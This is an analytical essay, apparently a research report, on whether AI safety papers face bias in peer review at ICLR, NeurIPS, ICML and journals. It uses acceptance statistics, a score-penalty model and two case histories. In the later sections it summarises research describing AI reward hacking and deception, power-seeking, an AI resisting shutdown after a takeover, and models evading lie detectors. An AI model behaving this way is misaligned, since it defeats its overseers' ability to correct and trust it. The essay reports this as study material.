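|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions | 19,525 | 27.4% | 1,800 | 24.7% | 0.90 |
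| Papers with a decision | 13,763 | 38.9% | 1,100 | 40.4% | 1.04 |

Safety papers do worse than average according to the first row and slightly better according to the second.

The first row is usually the better measure because it includes withdrawn papers. Paper Copilot lists mean scores at ICLR 2026 of 5.39 for accepted papers, 3.96 for rejected papers and 3.36 for withdrawn papers. Most withdrawn papers would evidently have been rejected, so leaving them out removes a field's worst results. It could also hide part of any penalty against a topic, since an author who gets three low scores because of a paper's topic has good reason to withdraw it before the decision.

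Submission counts will also be harder to compare across years. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers and new authors to one. Growth outside the established organisations might suggest that a large share of safety submissions comes from newcomers. If so, the one-paper limit could reduce safety's share of submissions for reasons unrelated to reviewing.

### Missing data on rejected safety papers

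No published study or dataset seems to compare the scores or acceptance rates of AI safety submissions with those of other papers. Outsiders couldn't make this comparison at most conferences. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of how predictable acceptance is, takes its conference submissions from ICLR alone because NeurIPS, ICML and COLM (the Conference on Language Modeling) publish only accepted papers on the OpenReview platform, plus the few rejected ones that NeurIPS authors choose to release.

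The closest published figure is old and covers a related subject. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) groups ICLR 2020 submissions by their titles, abstracts and keywords. Papers on black-box adversarial attacks, which fool a model without access to its inner workings, had the highest acceptance rate of any group, at 53.33%. The lowest rate was 10.53%, for papers on few-shot learning (learning a task from a handful of examples).

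Adversarial robustness was the largest safety subfield in the 2026 classification for 2020 to 2022, so this result is some evidence that a common kind of safety-related paper did well. But 53.33% could be as few as 8 papers out of 15, and with dozens of groups compared, part of the top group's lead will be luck. Research on adversarial attacks also rarely depends on any view about extinction.

ICLR authors choose a primary area for each paper, and one of the options for 2026 was "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". No acceptance rate for this area appears to have been published, and it would be a poor substitute for the acceptance rate of AI safety papers. Papers in this area include one on an attack that makes AI-based image compression produce distorted pictures and one on a method for training a shared model on data that its owners keep private. A low rate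 for the area could be entirely due to work on fairness or privacy, and the rate would leave out safety papers filed under other areas.

A better test would require little new work. The team that did the classification has released its prompts, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a dataset of ICLR 2026 submissions, including withdrawn papers, with their reviews and ratings. Someone could run the prompts on every submission and then compare scores, withdrawals and decisions.

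The researcher would have to use the submitted abstracts for both accepted and rejected papers, because authors sometimes revise a paper after acceptance. At ICML 2026, the titles of 45 safety papers had changed so much that the team could not retrieve the full text. If reviewers had persuaded some authors to drop a reference to loss of control, the final abstracts would not show it.

One year of data would be enough for a useful answer to the broad complaint. With 1,600 safety submissions and a true acceptance rate of 27.4%, the standard error is √(0.274 × 0.726 / 1,600), or about 1.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is 2.2 points either way, or about 0.08 on the relative acceptance rate, R. An R of 0.83 would therefore be clearly distinguishable from 1.

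The same test would be nearly useless for small subfields. With 20 submissions on control, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so reviewers could be accepting control papers at half the average rate and the difference might not be detectable.

### Work that authors never submit

Much AI safety work appears only as preprints, reports or blog posts, so even a complete record of conference submissions would omit it. The researchers who did the classification warn that their count misses all of this work.

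In an online discussion before any alignment journal existed, a researcher who proposed creating one gave four reasons why colleagues avoid peer review. Existing venues are slow, and a turnaround of about four months is considered good. They have few reviewers with expertise in alignment, so reviewers focus on side issues. Many reviews show little effort. Many alignment researchers have also never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept, so they have bad experiences and stop trying.

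Only the second reason is specific to AI safety, and it describes a lack of expertise rather than hostility. Authors in every field complain about slow and careless reviewing. The fourth reason has more to do with the authors' training than with the reviewers. An independent researcher in the same discussion agreed, saying the gap was too large to cross without a teacher. These are a few people's impressions, though, and nobody seems to have surveyed safety researchers about the papers they decided not to submit.

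The same researcher doubted that alignment researchers get good enough feedback from one another, because criticism from people with different assumptions is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use, so researchers probably seek too little of it. Avoiding hostile reviewers can therefore harm the work even when the hostility is real.

The data can also hide a penalty if researchers don't submit papers they expect to be rejected. Suppose safety researchers write 100 papers on resisting attacks and 100 on loss of control, and the overall acceptance rate is 27%. Reviewers would accept 27 of the first group but, because they object to the framing, only 15 of the second. If the researchers submit everything, 42 of 200 papers are accepted and R is 0.78. If they expect the objection and submit only 20 of the papers on loss of control, reviewers accept 3 of those, so 30 of 120 papers are accepted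 and R rises to 0.93. Reviewers still accept only 15% of the loss-of-control papers they see, but R is higher because most of the papers they would have rejected were never submitted.

### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 a group of researchers announced a journal for alignment work that existing venues serve badly. They argue that peer review directs scarce attention to the best new ideas, but that alignment research gets too little peer review and some kinds of work have no suitable pool of reviewers. Online forums are faster but don't certify quality or have much influence with institutions. The researchers particularly want careful theoretical work that a machine learning conference would probably reject because, for example, it doesn't improve results on an accepted benchmark.

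This diagnosis mostly concerns expertise, speed and fit. The founders do not claim that reviewers mark papers down for mentioning extinction, and they offer no acceptance data. The journal's existence is therefore evidence of dissatisfaction but not of topic bias.

The alignment journal plans to pay reviewers and hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. Each accepted paper will come with an abstract in which the reviewers explain what the paper contributes, who should read it and what its weaknesses are. Under *An alignment journal features and policies*, reviewers remain anonymous during review, but the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper.

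By early September 2026 the Alignment Journal had begun inviting selected manuscripts, and its organisers planned to open submissions to everyone in October. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* lists a senior editorial board of eight, which decides what to publish, and seven advisers, including Paul Christiano, who originated a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is contributing additional money.

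The journal's stated aim is to address the challenges of designing a superintelligent AI "that is aligned with human values", which rests on a premise that many conference reviewers would question. Its standard is that a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. An ICLR reviewer might reasonably give the same paper a low mark for significance because few people in machine learning would use the result. The two venues could therefore reach opposite decisions while both applying their criteria correctly.

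The editors share the premise, but they intend to reject without review benchmark papers, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and interpretability results with no formal claim about what such findings can establish. These criteria would probably exclude much of the safety work that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accept. The editors will also reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and for now they are unlikely to review work on AI ethics or governance.

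When a reader asked about highly speculative philosophy, one of the organisers of a new AI safety journal replied that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal in a technical field. An author might see similar caution from a conference reviewer as prejudice against AI safety, but these organisers founded their journal to promote the subject.

The journal is too new to have published results on how it treats different kinds of work. If it succeeds, it may also make conference data harder to interpret. It will not take papers that have appeared elsewhere unless they are substantially expanded, so some researchers will have to choose between the journal and a conference. If those with the most contested papers choose the journal, the relative acceptance rate of safety papers at conferences could rise even if conference reviewers treat such papers as they do now.

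## NeurIPS 2025 position papers and the cost of a score penalty

Many arguments about the dangers of AI don't come with new experiments or theorems, and machine learning conferences used to have little room for them. In 2014, NeurIPS instructed reviewers to check whether a submission was "merely a position paper", according to the guidelines reproduced in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). A position paper argues for a view, usually about what the field should do, and reviewers judge it more on its argument than on new results. ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025.

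The new track seemed well suited to contested framings. In its 2025 call for position papers, NeurIPS wrote that "Controversial topics are welcome" and that reviewers would judge whether a position deserved more exposure, regardless of whether they agreed with it. Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, also encouraged topics the community had not yet discussed.

### What reviewers had to judge

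Reviewers judged papers on seven criteria: a clear position, support for it, significance, potential for discussion, treatment of opposing views, clear writing and knowledge of the context. They could disagree with a paper's position but had to find its topic important and likely to lead to useful discussion at NeurIPS.

On most subjects, reviewers can easily separate whether they agree with a paper's position from whether they think its topic is important. For example, a reviewer can oppose government licensing of AI models and still consider licensing an important topic. This is harder with a paper arguing that AI could cause human extinction, because a reviewer who rejects that position also rejects the main reason for thinking the topic important.

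Authors also could not reply to reviewers in the usual way. In NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025), the organisers explained that rebuttals mostly clear up misunderstandings about experiments, and that they wanted debate about the substance of position papers to happen in public. Authors instead filled in a survey, available to area chairs, where they could report problems with a review and describe how they would change the paper. But if a reviewer mistook a warning about extinction for a confident prediction, the author could not correct the reviewer directly.

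### Why NeurIPS accepted only 40 papers

The track received 657 submissions, and the chairs desk-rejected 140 (21%). In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) write that they screened every paper by hand and looked at each desk rejection a second time. Their reasons for rejecting papers included arguments they had trouble understanding, incorrect formatting and titles that did not express the argument.

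The chairs also desk-rejected what they call "semi-technical" papers, which typically urged the community to adopt the authors' own method and offered benchmark results as evidence. This rule could exclude a paper that proposes a way to monitor AI agents and calls on all developers to use it, but it would equally exclude a paper promoting a faster training method. The chairs apologised for their terse explanations and let a few of the rejected papers through to review after what they describe as intense internal debate.

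Of the 657 position papers submitted, 496 remained after desk rejections and withdrawals, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40. That is 8.1% of the remaining papers and 6.1% of all submissions. The 6.1% rate is the fairer comparison with the main track's 24.52%.

The chairs' main explanation was that they had deliberately limited the number of accepted papers so they could give each author more attention, including new presentation formats and help with communicating the argument. They acknowledged that they had rejected papers with high scores, and that they had passed over some excellent papers because these were too technical or specialized for a broad discussion. In response to complaints about exclusivity and a narrow range of viewpoints, they recommended a higher acceptance rate for future years.

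NeurIPS (2026) later disclosed that about 35% of the reviewers were unresponsive, and the chairs had to find many emergency replacements. That probably made it harder to match unusual papers with reviewers who knew the subject.

A track with so few places can magnify the effect of a small bias among its reviewers, but none of this suggests that the chairs were hostile to any view about AI risk.

### What a penalty costs near a high bar

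Suppose that papers' mean scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the conference accepts every paper above a bar z. If Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z, the acceptance rate is 1 − Φ(z). Now suppose reviewers mark down every paper on one topic by d standard deviations. To get in, a paper on that topic must be good enough to score z + d without the penalty, so the topic's acceptance rate is

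1 − Φ(z + d).

With a penalty of d = 0.2, the results at three bars are:

| Acceptance rate without penalty | Bar (z) | Rate with penalty | Acceptances lost per 1,000 papers | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 42.1% | 79 | 16% |
| 27.4% (ICLR 2026) | 0.60 | 21.2% | 62 | 23% |
| 8.1% (position track) | 1.40 | 5.5% | 26 | 32% |

When the bar is higher, the penalty removes fewer papers in total but a larger share of those that would otherwise have been accepted. A bell curve thins out quickly in its upper tail, so most of the papers above a high bar are only just above it. For a small penalty d, the relative loss is roughly d × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where φ(z) is the height of the curve at the bar and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of papers above it. The fraction φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)) is 0.80 at the lowest of the three bars, 1.22 at the middle one and 1.85 at the highest.

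A penalty of 0.2 standard deviations is small in terms of actual scores. It is about 0.26 points on the 1-to-10 scale that NeurIPS used in 2014, roughly the average effect if one reviewer in four takes off a single point. The estimate uses Cortes and Lawrence's analysis of about 6,000 reviews from that year. They divided the variance of the scores into 1.28 for the opinion that a paper's reviewers share, 1.27 for each reviewer's individual opinion, and 0.24 for reviewers' general strictness or leniency. After adjusting for strictness, the mean of three reviews has a variance of 1.28 + 1.27/3, or 1.70, and a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

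The calculation assumes that every paper on the topic receives the same penalty, that these papers are otherwise as good as the rest, and that there are too few of them to change the acceptance threshold. The result for the position track also depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, because it concerns the extreme upper end of the distribution. If scores there fell off exponentially instead, the same penalty would reduce these papers' chance of acceptance by the same proportion at an 8% acceptance rate as at 27%.

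It also assumes that acceptance depends only on scores, which was not true in 2025. Suppose area chairs' own judgement varies independently of the scores and has equal weight. The sum of the two has a standard deviation √2 times that of the scores, so the reviewers' penalty is only 0.14 of the new standard deviation. At the position track's bar, the topic's acceptance rate then falls to 6.2%, a relative loss of 24%, rather than the 5.5% expected from scores alone. If the area chairs share the reviewers' objection and apply an equal penalty of their own, their discretion leaves the topic worse off than scores alone would, with an acceptance rate of 4.6%, a loss of 43%.

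A quota by topic would remove the effect of a penalty that applies equally to the whole topic. If NeurIPS had reserved four of the 40 places for papers on AI risk, those papers would have competed only with one another, and marking them all down by the same amount would not have changed their ranking. But if reviewers penalized mentions of extinction in particular, a paper that mentions it could still lose its place to another AI risk paper that doesn't.

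A limit of three papers per topic, by contrast, would give a topic with 80 submissions an acceptance rate below 4%, however good its scores. NeurIPS doesn't mention either kind of rule for its position track. ICML has used something like a quota for its best-paper awards. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first list of candidates included papers from all eight main subject areas, partly to compensate for differences in standards between areas.

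### The consistency experiments

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on which reviewers a paper gets. In 2014 the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43 (25.9%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

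As programme chairs in 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger version, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They gave each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random into two committees without telling them about the experiment.

The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions.

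Many of the disagreements were mild. When the organisers later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews, they judged the paper borderline in 48% of their responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. Some authors put more effort into replying to the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have affected the results.

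Luck mattered more when the bar for acceptance was higher. If NeurIPS had accepted only the strongest 16% of the duplicated papers, each committee would have rejected 63.2% of the other's choices. If it had accepted only the 3% or so that the committees picked for talks and special mention, the figure would have been about 89%. One committee picked 29 papers for this group and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists.

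The position track's 8.1% acceptance rate lies between these levels. In 2021 the two committees' final mean scores had a correlation of 0.586. If position paper scores had the same correlation and followed a bell curve, two committees that each accepted the top 8.1% would reject about 65% of each other's choices. This estimate is rough because reviewers of position papers may agree more or less than reviewers of technical ones.

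The level of disagreement at ICLR seems to be similar. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate a second committee for each paper and estimated that the two committees would disagree 20–25% of the time. This may be slightly too low, because the same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the real figure was 26.6% among papers that were not withdrawn. Huang found no reliable evidence that decisions have become less consistent over time.

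Neither experiment could detect a penalty that all reviewers share. If everyone on both committees marks a paper down for mentioning extinction, both will probably reject it, and the result will count as agreement. Cortes and Lawrence's division of the variance has the same problem. They call the part of the score that reviewers share "objective quality", but a shared dislike of a topic would also count towards it.

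For this reason, more consistent reviewing would not necessarily be fairer. Assigning more reviewers to each paper would reduce the role of luck, but it would not remove a penalty that reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that some inconsistency may be useful, because it can stop conferences from rejecting a particular type of paper every time.

### One rejection and many

Because most papers fail at a high bar, a single rejection is very weak evidence of bias. In the model above, a typical paper in the position track has a 91.9% chance of rejection without a penalty and a 94.5% chance with one. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of such a penalty should therefore raise that to only 50.7% after seeing one rejection. Even if the penalty were 0.5 standard deviations, the probability would rise only to 51.4%.

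Authors tend to overrate this evidence. In a survey alongside the 2021 experiment, the median author gave their paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual acceptance rate was about 26%. An author who expects acceptance will look for a special explanation for a rejection, and can easily blame an unpopular topic.

A penalty too small to detect in one decision can still matter over many. At ICLR's acceptance rate, a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations means 62 fewer acceptances for every 1,000 papers submitted on a topic. Rejected work often appears elsewhere. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 in other venues. But resubmitting takes time, and the delay was worse for position papers in 2025 because NeurIPS announced its decisions so late that some authors missed other conferences' deadlines.

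A penalty of this size is also hard to detect in acceptance rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 380 papers on the topic at a conference that accepts 27.4% of submissions. At an acceptance rate of 8.1%, they would need about 780, which is more than the entire NeurIPS track received in 2025. Scores contain more information than decisions, so about 200 papers would be enough if the researcher could see all the scores. Even then, a disparity in scores would show a penalty only if the papers on the topic were as good as the others.

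### Contested papers that did well

Position tracks have accepted and honoured papers that many in the field might find unwelcome. ICML gave its 2026 Outstanding Position Paper Award to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) and also selected it for a talk. Ball and Hackemann argue that the techniques developers use to stop models from giving harmful answers work equally well for censorship and propaganda. The techniques don't determine which answers count as harmful, so the result depends on who decides.

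Ball and Hackemann apply this argument to each stage of building a chatbot. Developers can remove subjects from the training data, train the model to prefer some answers over others, or add hidden instructions and filters once it is in use. For example, Chinese regulators reportedly require companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also discuss private companies, citing changes Elon Musk made to the chatbot Grok after disagreeing with its answers. They want alignment research to continue, but they also want researchers to consider how others might misuse it and auditors to test models for censorship.

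The two chairs of the ICML track read all the nominated papers independently and ranked them almost identically. They praised this one for challenging the assumption that people in the field are a force for good. The award is evidence that reviewers and chairs can reward criticism of safety research. It is much weaker evidence about how they treat arguments about extinction, because a reviewer can accept every premise of the paper without believing that AI might escape human control.

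Other accepted papers also challenge common views. ICML chose *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work* for a talk in 2025, according to dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, claims that AI capabilities have grown exponentially since 2019, and ICML's *2026 position papers* (2026) lists a paper disputing this.

Conferences have accepted papers that criticize their own practices. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) argue in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, an ICML position paper, that some reviewers neglect their work because they face no consequences. NeurIPS (2025) held a panel on three "challenging" position papers, including one calling for a special track for refutations of published research.

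A technical paper provides more direct evidence on framing. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which studies what happens when developers train language models against lie detectors, received an honourable mention at ICML 2026. In the official commendation, the judges said the paper's talk of deception and honesty in models "can appear somewhat anthropomorphic", but praised it for tackling an important problem. Their reservation about the framing did not prevent the honourable mention, though it may have kept the paper from winning the main award.

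These examples show that contested work is not completely shut out, but it could still face a moderate penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations, about two thirds of the papers that would otherwise be accepted to the NeurIPS track would still get in, so a list of accepted papers would look much the same with or without the penalty.

### Missing data on topics

Neither NeurIPS nor ICML appears to have published a breakdown of rejected position papers by topic, so outsiders cannot tell whether papers on AI risk did worse than others. The closest evidence is a remark by the chairs of the 2026 NeurIPS track that many people perceived a bias against technical topics in 2025. The chairs attribute this partly to the desk rejection of semi-technical papers, but accept that reviewers' expertise may also have been too narrow. For 2026 they decided to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with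 the other tracks and to restore the discussion between authors and reviewers.

NeurIPS also changed the criteria in its 2026 call, which puts more weight on how well authors argue for a position and no longer states explicitly that reviewers need not agree with it. The call adds that the urgency or importance of a position "does not justify a lack of rigorous argument in its favour". This applies to every topic, but it will matter most to authors who rely on the scale of a possible catastrophe to make up for thin evidence that it will happen.

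The two years will also be difficult to compare because many of the 2026 submissions may be AI-generated. In a preliminary check, AI-detection software flagged every part of 273 of the track's 969 submissions that year (NeurIPS, 2026). If such papers are more common on some topics than others, they could change a topic's acceptance rate even if reviewers' attitudes to it stayed the same.

Authors in 2026 could also state which disciplines or methods their paper used. If NeurIPS published scores and decisions by these categories, outsiders could check whether philosophical arguments do worse than experimental ones. They would still need the text of the rejected submissions to test whether papers about extinction are at a disadvantage.

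## Two papers on loss of human control and their referees

Referees' reports contain the reasons for decisions, which acceptance rates leave out. Outsiders can partly reconstruct the publication histories of two papers about humans losing control of AI. One is an economics paper submitted to a string of journals, and the other is a machine learning paper submitted to two conferences. Both were rejected before they were published, and their authors have made some of the reasons public.

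### A model of growth and extinction

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or does it similarly permanent harm. The paper is about transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.

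They build p(doom) from four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a given period, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. After a takeover, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing (misalignment). If its goals start out right, p₄ is the chance that it is not corrigible, meaning that it can't correct those goals when they later turn out to be wrong. Then

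p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The first term covers AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers AI that goes wrong later. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the terms are 0.125 and 0.0625, so p(doom) is about 19%. Very different beliefs can produce nearly the same total. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive but thinks people will probably stay in charge (p₁ = 1, p₂ = p₃ = 0.3, p₄ = 0.5) gets about 20%.

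In this model, a takeover brings growth as well as risk. Output requires both physical equipment and information processing, and computers can do more and more of the processing. But as long as some essential task still needs a person, that task limits growth. Growiec and Prettner count high-level decisions among such tasks, so growth can explode only if AI makes those decisions too. It could then approach 20–30% a year, the historical growth rate of computing power.

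To compare the outcomes, they imagine a benevolent planner who adds up human welfare over time:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) M(t) dt.

C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing people get from it, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive at time t. With a constant extinction risk of 1% a year, for example, M(t) is e^(−0.01t) and humanity can expect to last another 100 years.

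The main result is that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If nobody could remove the risk completely, the planner might prefer not to develop transformative AI.

This depends largely on whether wellbeing has a ceiling. Suppose extinction is worth 0, life with slow growth is worth 90, and life with unlimited wealth is worth 100, the maximum. The planner accepts a probability of extinction p only if (1 − p) × 100 is more than 90, so p must be below 10%. Even a 1% risk lowers the expected value by about one point, a tenth of what unlimited wealth adds. If there were no ceiling and life with unlimited wealth were worth 900, the planner would accept any risk below 90%. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that unbounded wellbeing can reverse their conclusion about whether to develop the technology, but they find that the planner would still pay a lot to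 make it safer.

### Eight rejections

Growiec says that audiences at conferences and seminars received the paper well, but that editors desk-rejected it seven times. Another journal sent it to two referees and then rejected it.

The seven desk rejections prove less the more often those journals desk-reject other papers, and Growiec names only one of the journals. If each editor independently rejected half of all submissions, one paper in 128 would be rejected seven times in a row. If each rejected 80%, about one in five would be. At either rate, the true share is probably higher, because editors who read the same paper may all notice the same weakness.

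The journal Growiec names is *Futures*, which publishes interdisciplinary work on anticipating the future. Its editors wrote that the topic was outside the journal's scope, which is odd for a paper about possible futures. They may have meant that a mathematical growth model was wrong for their readers. The sentence Growiec quotes mentions only the topic, but rejection letters often use stock phrases, so it is weak evidence of what the editors thought.

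### The referees' objections

The first referee complained that the probabilities were highly subjective and lacked empirical support, and the second made much the same point. Growiec replied that the probabilities have to be subjective, because measuring them would require past cases in which humanity lost control of a superhuman AI and died out. He added that the argument does not depend on a particular probability, since even a very small one would justify more investment.

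He is right that any theory about an unprecedented event needs probabilities that nobody has measured. The same objection would apply to a model of nuclear war between great powers. In the published version, he and Prettner also call their values for p₁ to p₄ illustrations. They list nine combinations, with p(doom) ranging from 0.01% to 95%.

But the amount worth spending depends on the probability. In the example with the ceiling, removing a 1% risk is worth a hundred times as much as removing a 0.01% risk. Most growth theorists can check at least some of their numbers against economic data, so this objection is weaker against their work. The referee could reasonably ask whether the world is still underinvesting in safety if the risk is at the bottom of the range. Growiec and Prettner report that their results hold for a wide variety of parameter choices, which is the right kind of answer.

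The first referee also found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility too abstract, without "actionable technical or institutional implementation pathways". Growiec replied that nobody has solved alignment, so there are no such pathways to describe.

This is the weakest objection because it would rule out much of theoretical economics. Growth models usually include a variable for the level of technology, and referees don't expect their authors to explain how to invent things. The paper defines alignment as the AI's objective being fully compatible with human social welfare, which is precise enough for a model. According to Growiec, the referee also wrote "correctability" instead of "corrigibility". That may be a slip, or it may mean the referee didn't know the literature.

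The referee's third objection was that the paper is "overly absolute" in treating an AI takeover as irreversible. Growiec responded with a joke about film heroes who beat the machines. The published paper gives a better answer. Growiec and Prettner expect AI capabilities to keep growing faster than human ones, and they argue that an AI in control would prevent anyone from switching it off or reprogramming it, because either would stop it from achieving its goals.

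Reviewers can still doubt this, and their objection would be specific to the contested premise and would not apply to other economic theory. But the model could easily accommodate it. If people have a probability r of regaining control before the harm is permanent, p(doom) is multiplied by 1 − r. With r = 0.2, the 19% in the first example falls to 15%. The main result would still hold because it also applies to small risks. A referee could fairly ask for this change, but the objection is a poor reason to reject the paper.

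### Unfamiliar theory or an unwelcome subject

In the objections Growiec quotes, no one calls extinction too fanciful a subject for economics. He suspects that the idea of extinction scares editors, and that they see nothing to gain from publishing a prediction if nobody would be alive to credit them when it came true. He offers no evidence for either suspicion.

Growiec's other explanations are more ordinary. He says that journals prefer empirical papers, which he considers a mistake for AI because it changes faster than researchers can collect data on it. In a separate online comment, he wrote that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and editors avoid risk, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a framework he helped develop, which divides the economy into hardware and software instead of the usual capital and labour. The preferences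 for empirical work and familiar models would also hurt a theoretical paper that used this framework to predict that AI will make everyone rich.

### Publication in *Economic Modelling*

*Economic Modelling* eventually published the paper in volume 163 (2026), according to Growiec's university page. He and Prettner thank two anonymous reviewers and the editor Angus Chu, whom the University of Macau's *Editorial Positions* (2026) lists as the journal's co-editor-in-chief. The first draft dates from March 2025, and the replication files for the published article (Growiec and Prettner 2026) date from May 2026. The fourteen months between them are not long for an economics paper, even though this one was rejected at least eight times.

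Growiec and Prettner kept "p(doom)" in the title and human extinction in the abstract, so *Economic Modelling* did not make them hide the subject. They did tone down the abstract a little. The April 2025 working paper called current AI safety efforts "vastly insufficient", but the 2026 version calls them just "insufficient" and omits a sentence on the need for stronger safeguards. The reviewers may have asked for these changes, or the authors may have decided on them alone. The introduction still refers to "an alarming underinvestment" in safety research.

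Growiec points to other exceptions. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, warned of existential risk from AI in a leading journal, and the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, invited economists to contribute to a volume on transformative AI. Neither is typical. Growiec thinks Jones's reputation helped him, and invited authors don't face the usual competition for space.

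Growiec's own *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, published in *Technological and Economic Development of Economy* in 2024, is a better counterexample. A researcher who replied to his complaint had also got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, after many rejections. They had found it even harder to publish on how to survive a nuclear winter, so the difficulty may extend to catastrophes in general. We would expect a moderate penalty to lead to success after many attempts, but this pattern is also common in ordinary competition for journal space.

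### The alignment paper at ICML

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) addresses machine learning researchers. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks, could become dangerous if developers train it like today's most capable models. Richard Ngo was at OpenAI at the time.

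Their argument starts with deception. Developers reward a model for behaviour that looks good to them, so it could learn behaviour that only looks good. For example, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the ball.

An AGI could then acquire goals that extend beyond its training, much as InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Finally, it could seek power because resources and influence are useful for almost any goal. Ngo and his co-authors conclude that such systems would be hard to align and might seem aligned when they were not.

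ICML rejected the paper in 2023. The evidence about the reasons comes mainly from Ngo, whose Twitter post a critic copied into a mocking forum thread called *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*. Ngo wrote that ICML allowed position papers but had found the paper's key concerns too "speculative", which made the paper "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work".

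In *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a blogger who admired the paper adds that the reviewers liked it but the chair vetoed it as too speculative. The blogger doesn't name the conference or a source, though the wording fits Ngo's post. If the story is true, an audit of ICML's scores would have shown that a well-reviewed paper was rejected, but not the reason.

The critic's thread also quotes ICML's criteria, which allowed both theoretical and empirical papers. Reviewers would consider whether results were "objectively established and/or their potential for scientific and technological impact". Because of the "and/or", a paper could in principle be accepted for its potential impact alone. Assuming that Ngo quoted the decision fairly, a chair who insisted on established technical work would have been stricter than these criteria. But the chair could also have thought that such an uncertain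 argument had little potential for impact. To find out whether this was a double standard, we would need to know how ICML treated other position papers that year.

### Was the paper too speculative?

The blogger thought the paper clearly deserved academic discussion but found a gap in its central argument. To threaten civilisation, an AI would need goals that cover long periods and large parts of the world. Ngo and his co-authors observe that humans evolved to seek the approval of a few neighbours, and that some now seek the approval of millions. The blogger replies that humans are a single example, and that nobody knows exactly why some of them became so ambitious.

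The blogger also doubts that a need for resources leads to a desire for unlimited power. A man who wants to be a good father needs some money to look after his children, but not all the money in the world. An AI that runs a supermarket chain might likewise plan cleverly for the business and have no interest in anything else. The blogger concedes that training could keep reinforcing a small desire for influence until it became large, but says Ngo and his co-authors need a theory of when this would happen.

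This is a serious objection from someone sympathetic to the paper and worried about the same risk. It suggests that "speculative" was a fair description of part of the argument. The blogger and the chair may have agreed about the gap and disagreed only about whether a conference should publish a position paper with such a gap.

### What changed before ICLR accepted it

ICLR accepted a revised version of the paper for its 2024 conference. The abstracts of three versions show how the presentation changed.

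- In a 2022 forum report, also called *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo wrote that without substantial action AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable for humans.
- In the preprint, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued that AGIs "could learn" to pursue such goals, and that misaligned AGIs might "irreversibly undermine human control over the world".
- In the ICLR version, they describe a position paper on the technical difficulty of aligning "hypothetical AGI systems". The abstract promises a review of emerging evidence and no longer mentions an irreversible loss of control.

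In the thread, the critic had singled out the line about irreversible loss of control as one that can't have helped at ICML. Removing the most contested part of the framing may have helped the paper get into ICLR, but it wasn't the only change. The authors had also given the evidence more prominence, and researchers had had another year to get used to systems like GPT-4. The paper also got new reviewers, and the NeurIPS consistency experiments showed that this can be enough to reverse a decision.

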